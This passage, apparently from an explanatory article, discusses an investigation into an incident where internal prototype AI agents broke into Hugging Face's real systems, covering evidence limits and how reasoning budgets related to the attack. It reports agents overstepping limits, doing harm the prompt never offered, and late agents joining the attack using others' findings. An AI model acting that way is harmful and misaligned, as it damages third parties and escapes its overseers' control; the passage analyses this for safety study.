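The investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which is useful evidence of motive but may leave out some of a model's reasons. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much text to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. It couldn't run the main model itself, and its investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

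According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that model was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The proportion of agents that joined the attack is therefore not an estimate of how often a released product would do so. But unlike the agents in the survival simulations, these agents broke into real systems and did harm that the prompt hadn't offered as an option.

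OpenAI wasn't trying to compare different horizons, but it noticed that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into a task, and that agents with extremely large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. A smaller budget might have stopped many of them before they reached Hugging Face. But agents with impossible tasks also tended to keep going for longer, so task difficulty could explain part of this pattern. Limiting how long an agent can work also doesn't limit how far ahead it cares. Agents that arrived during the attack joined in almost at once by using what the others had already found, and an agent with a small budget could have done the same.
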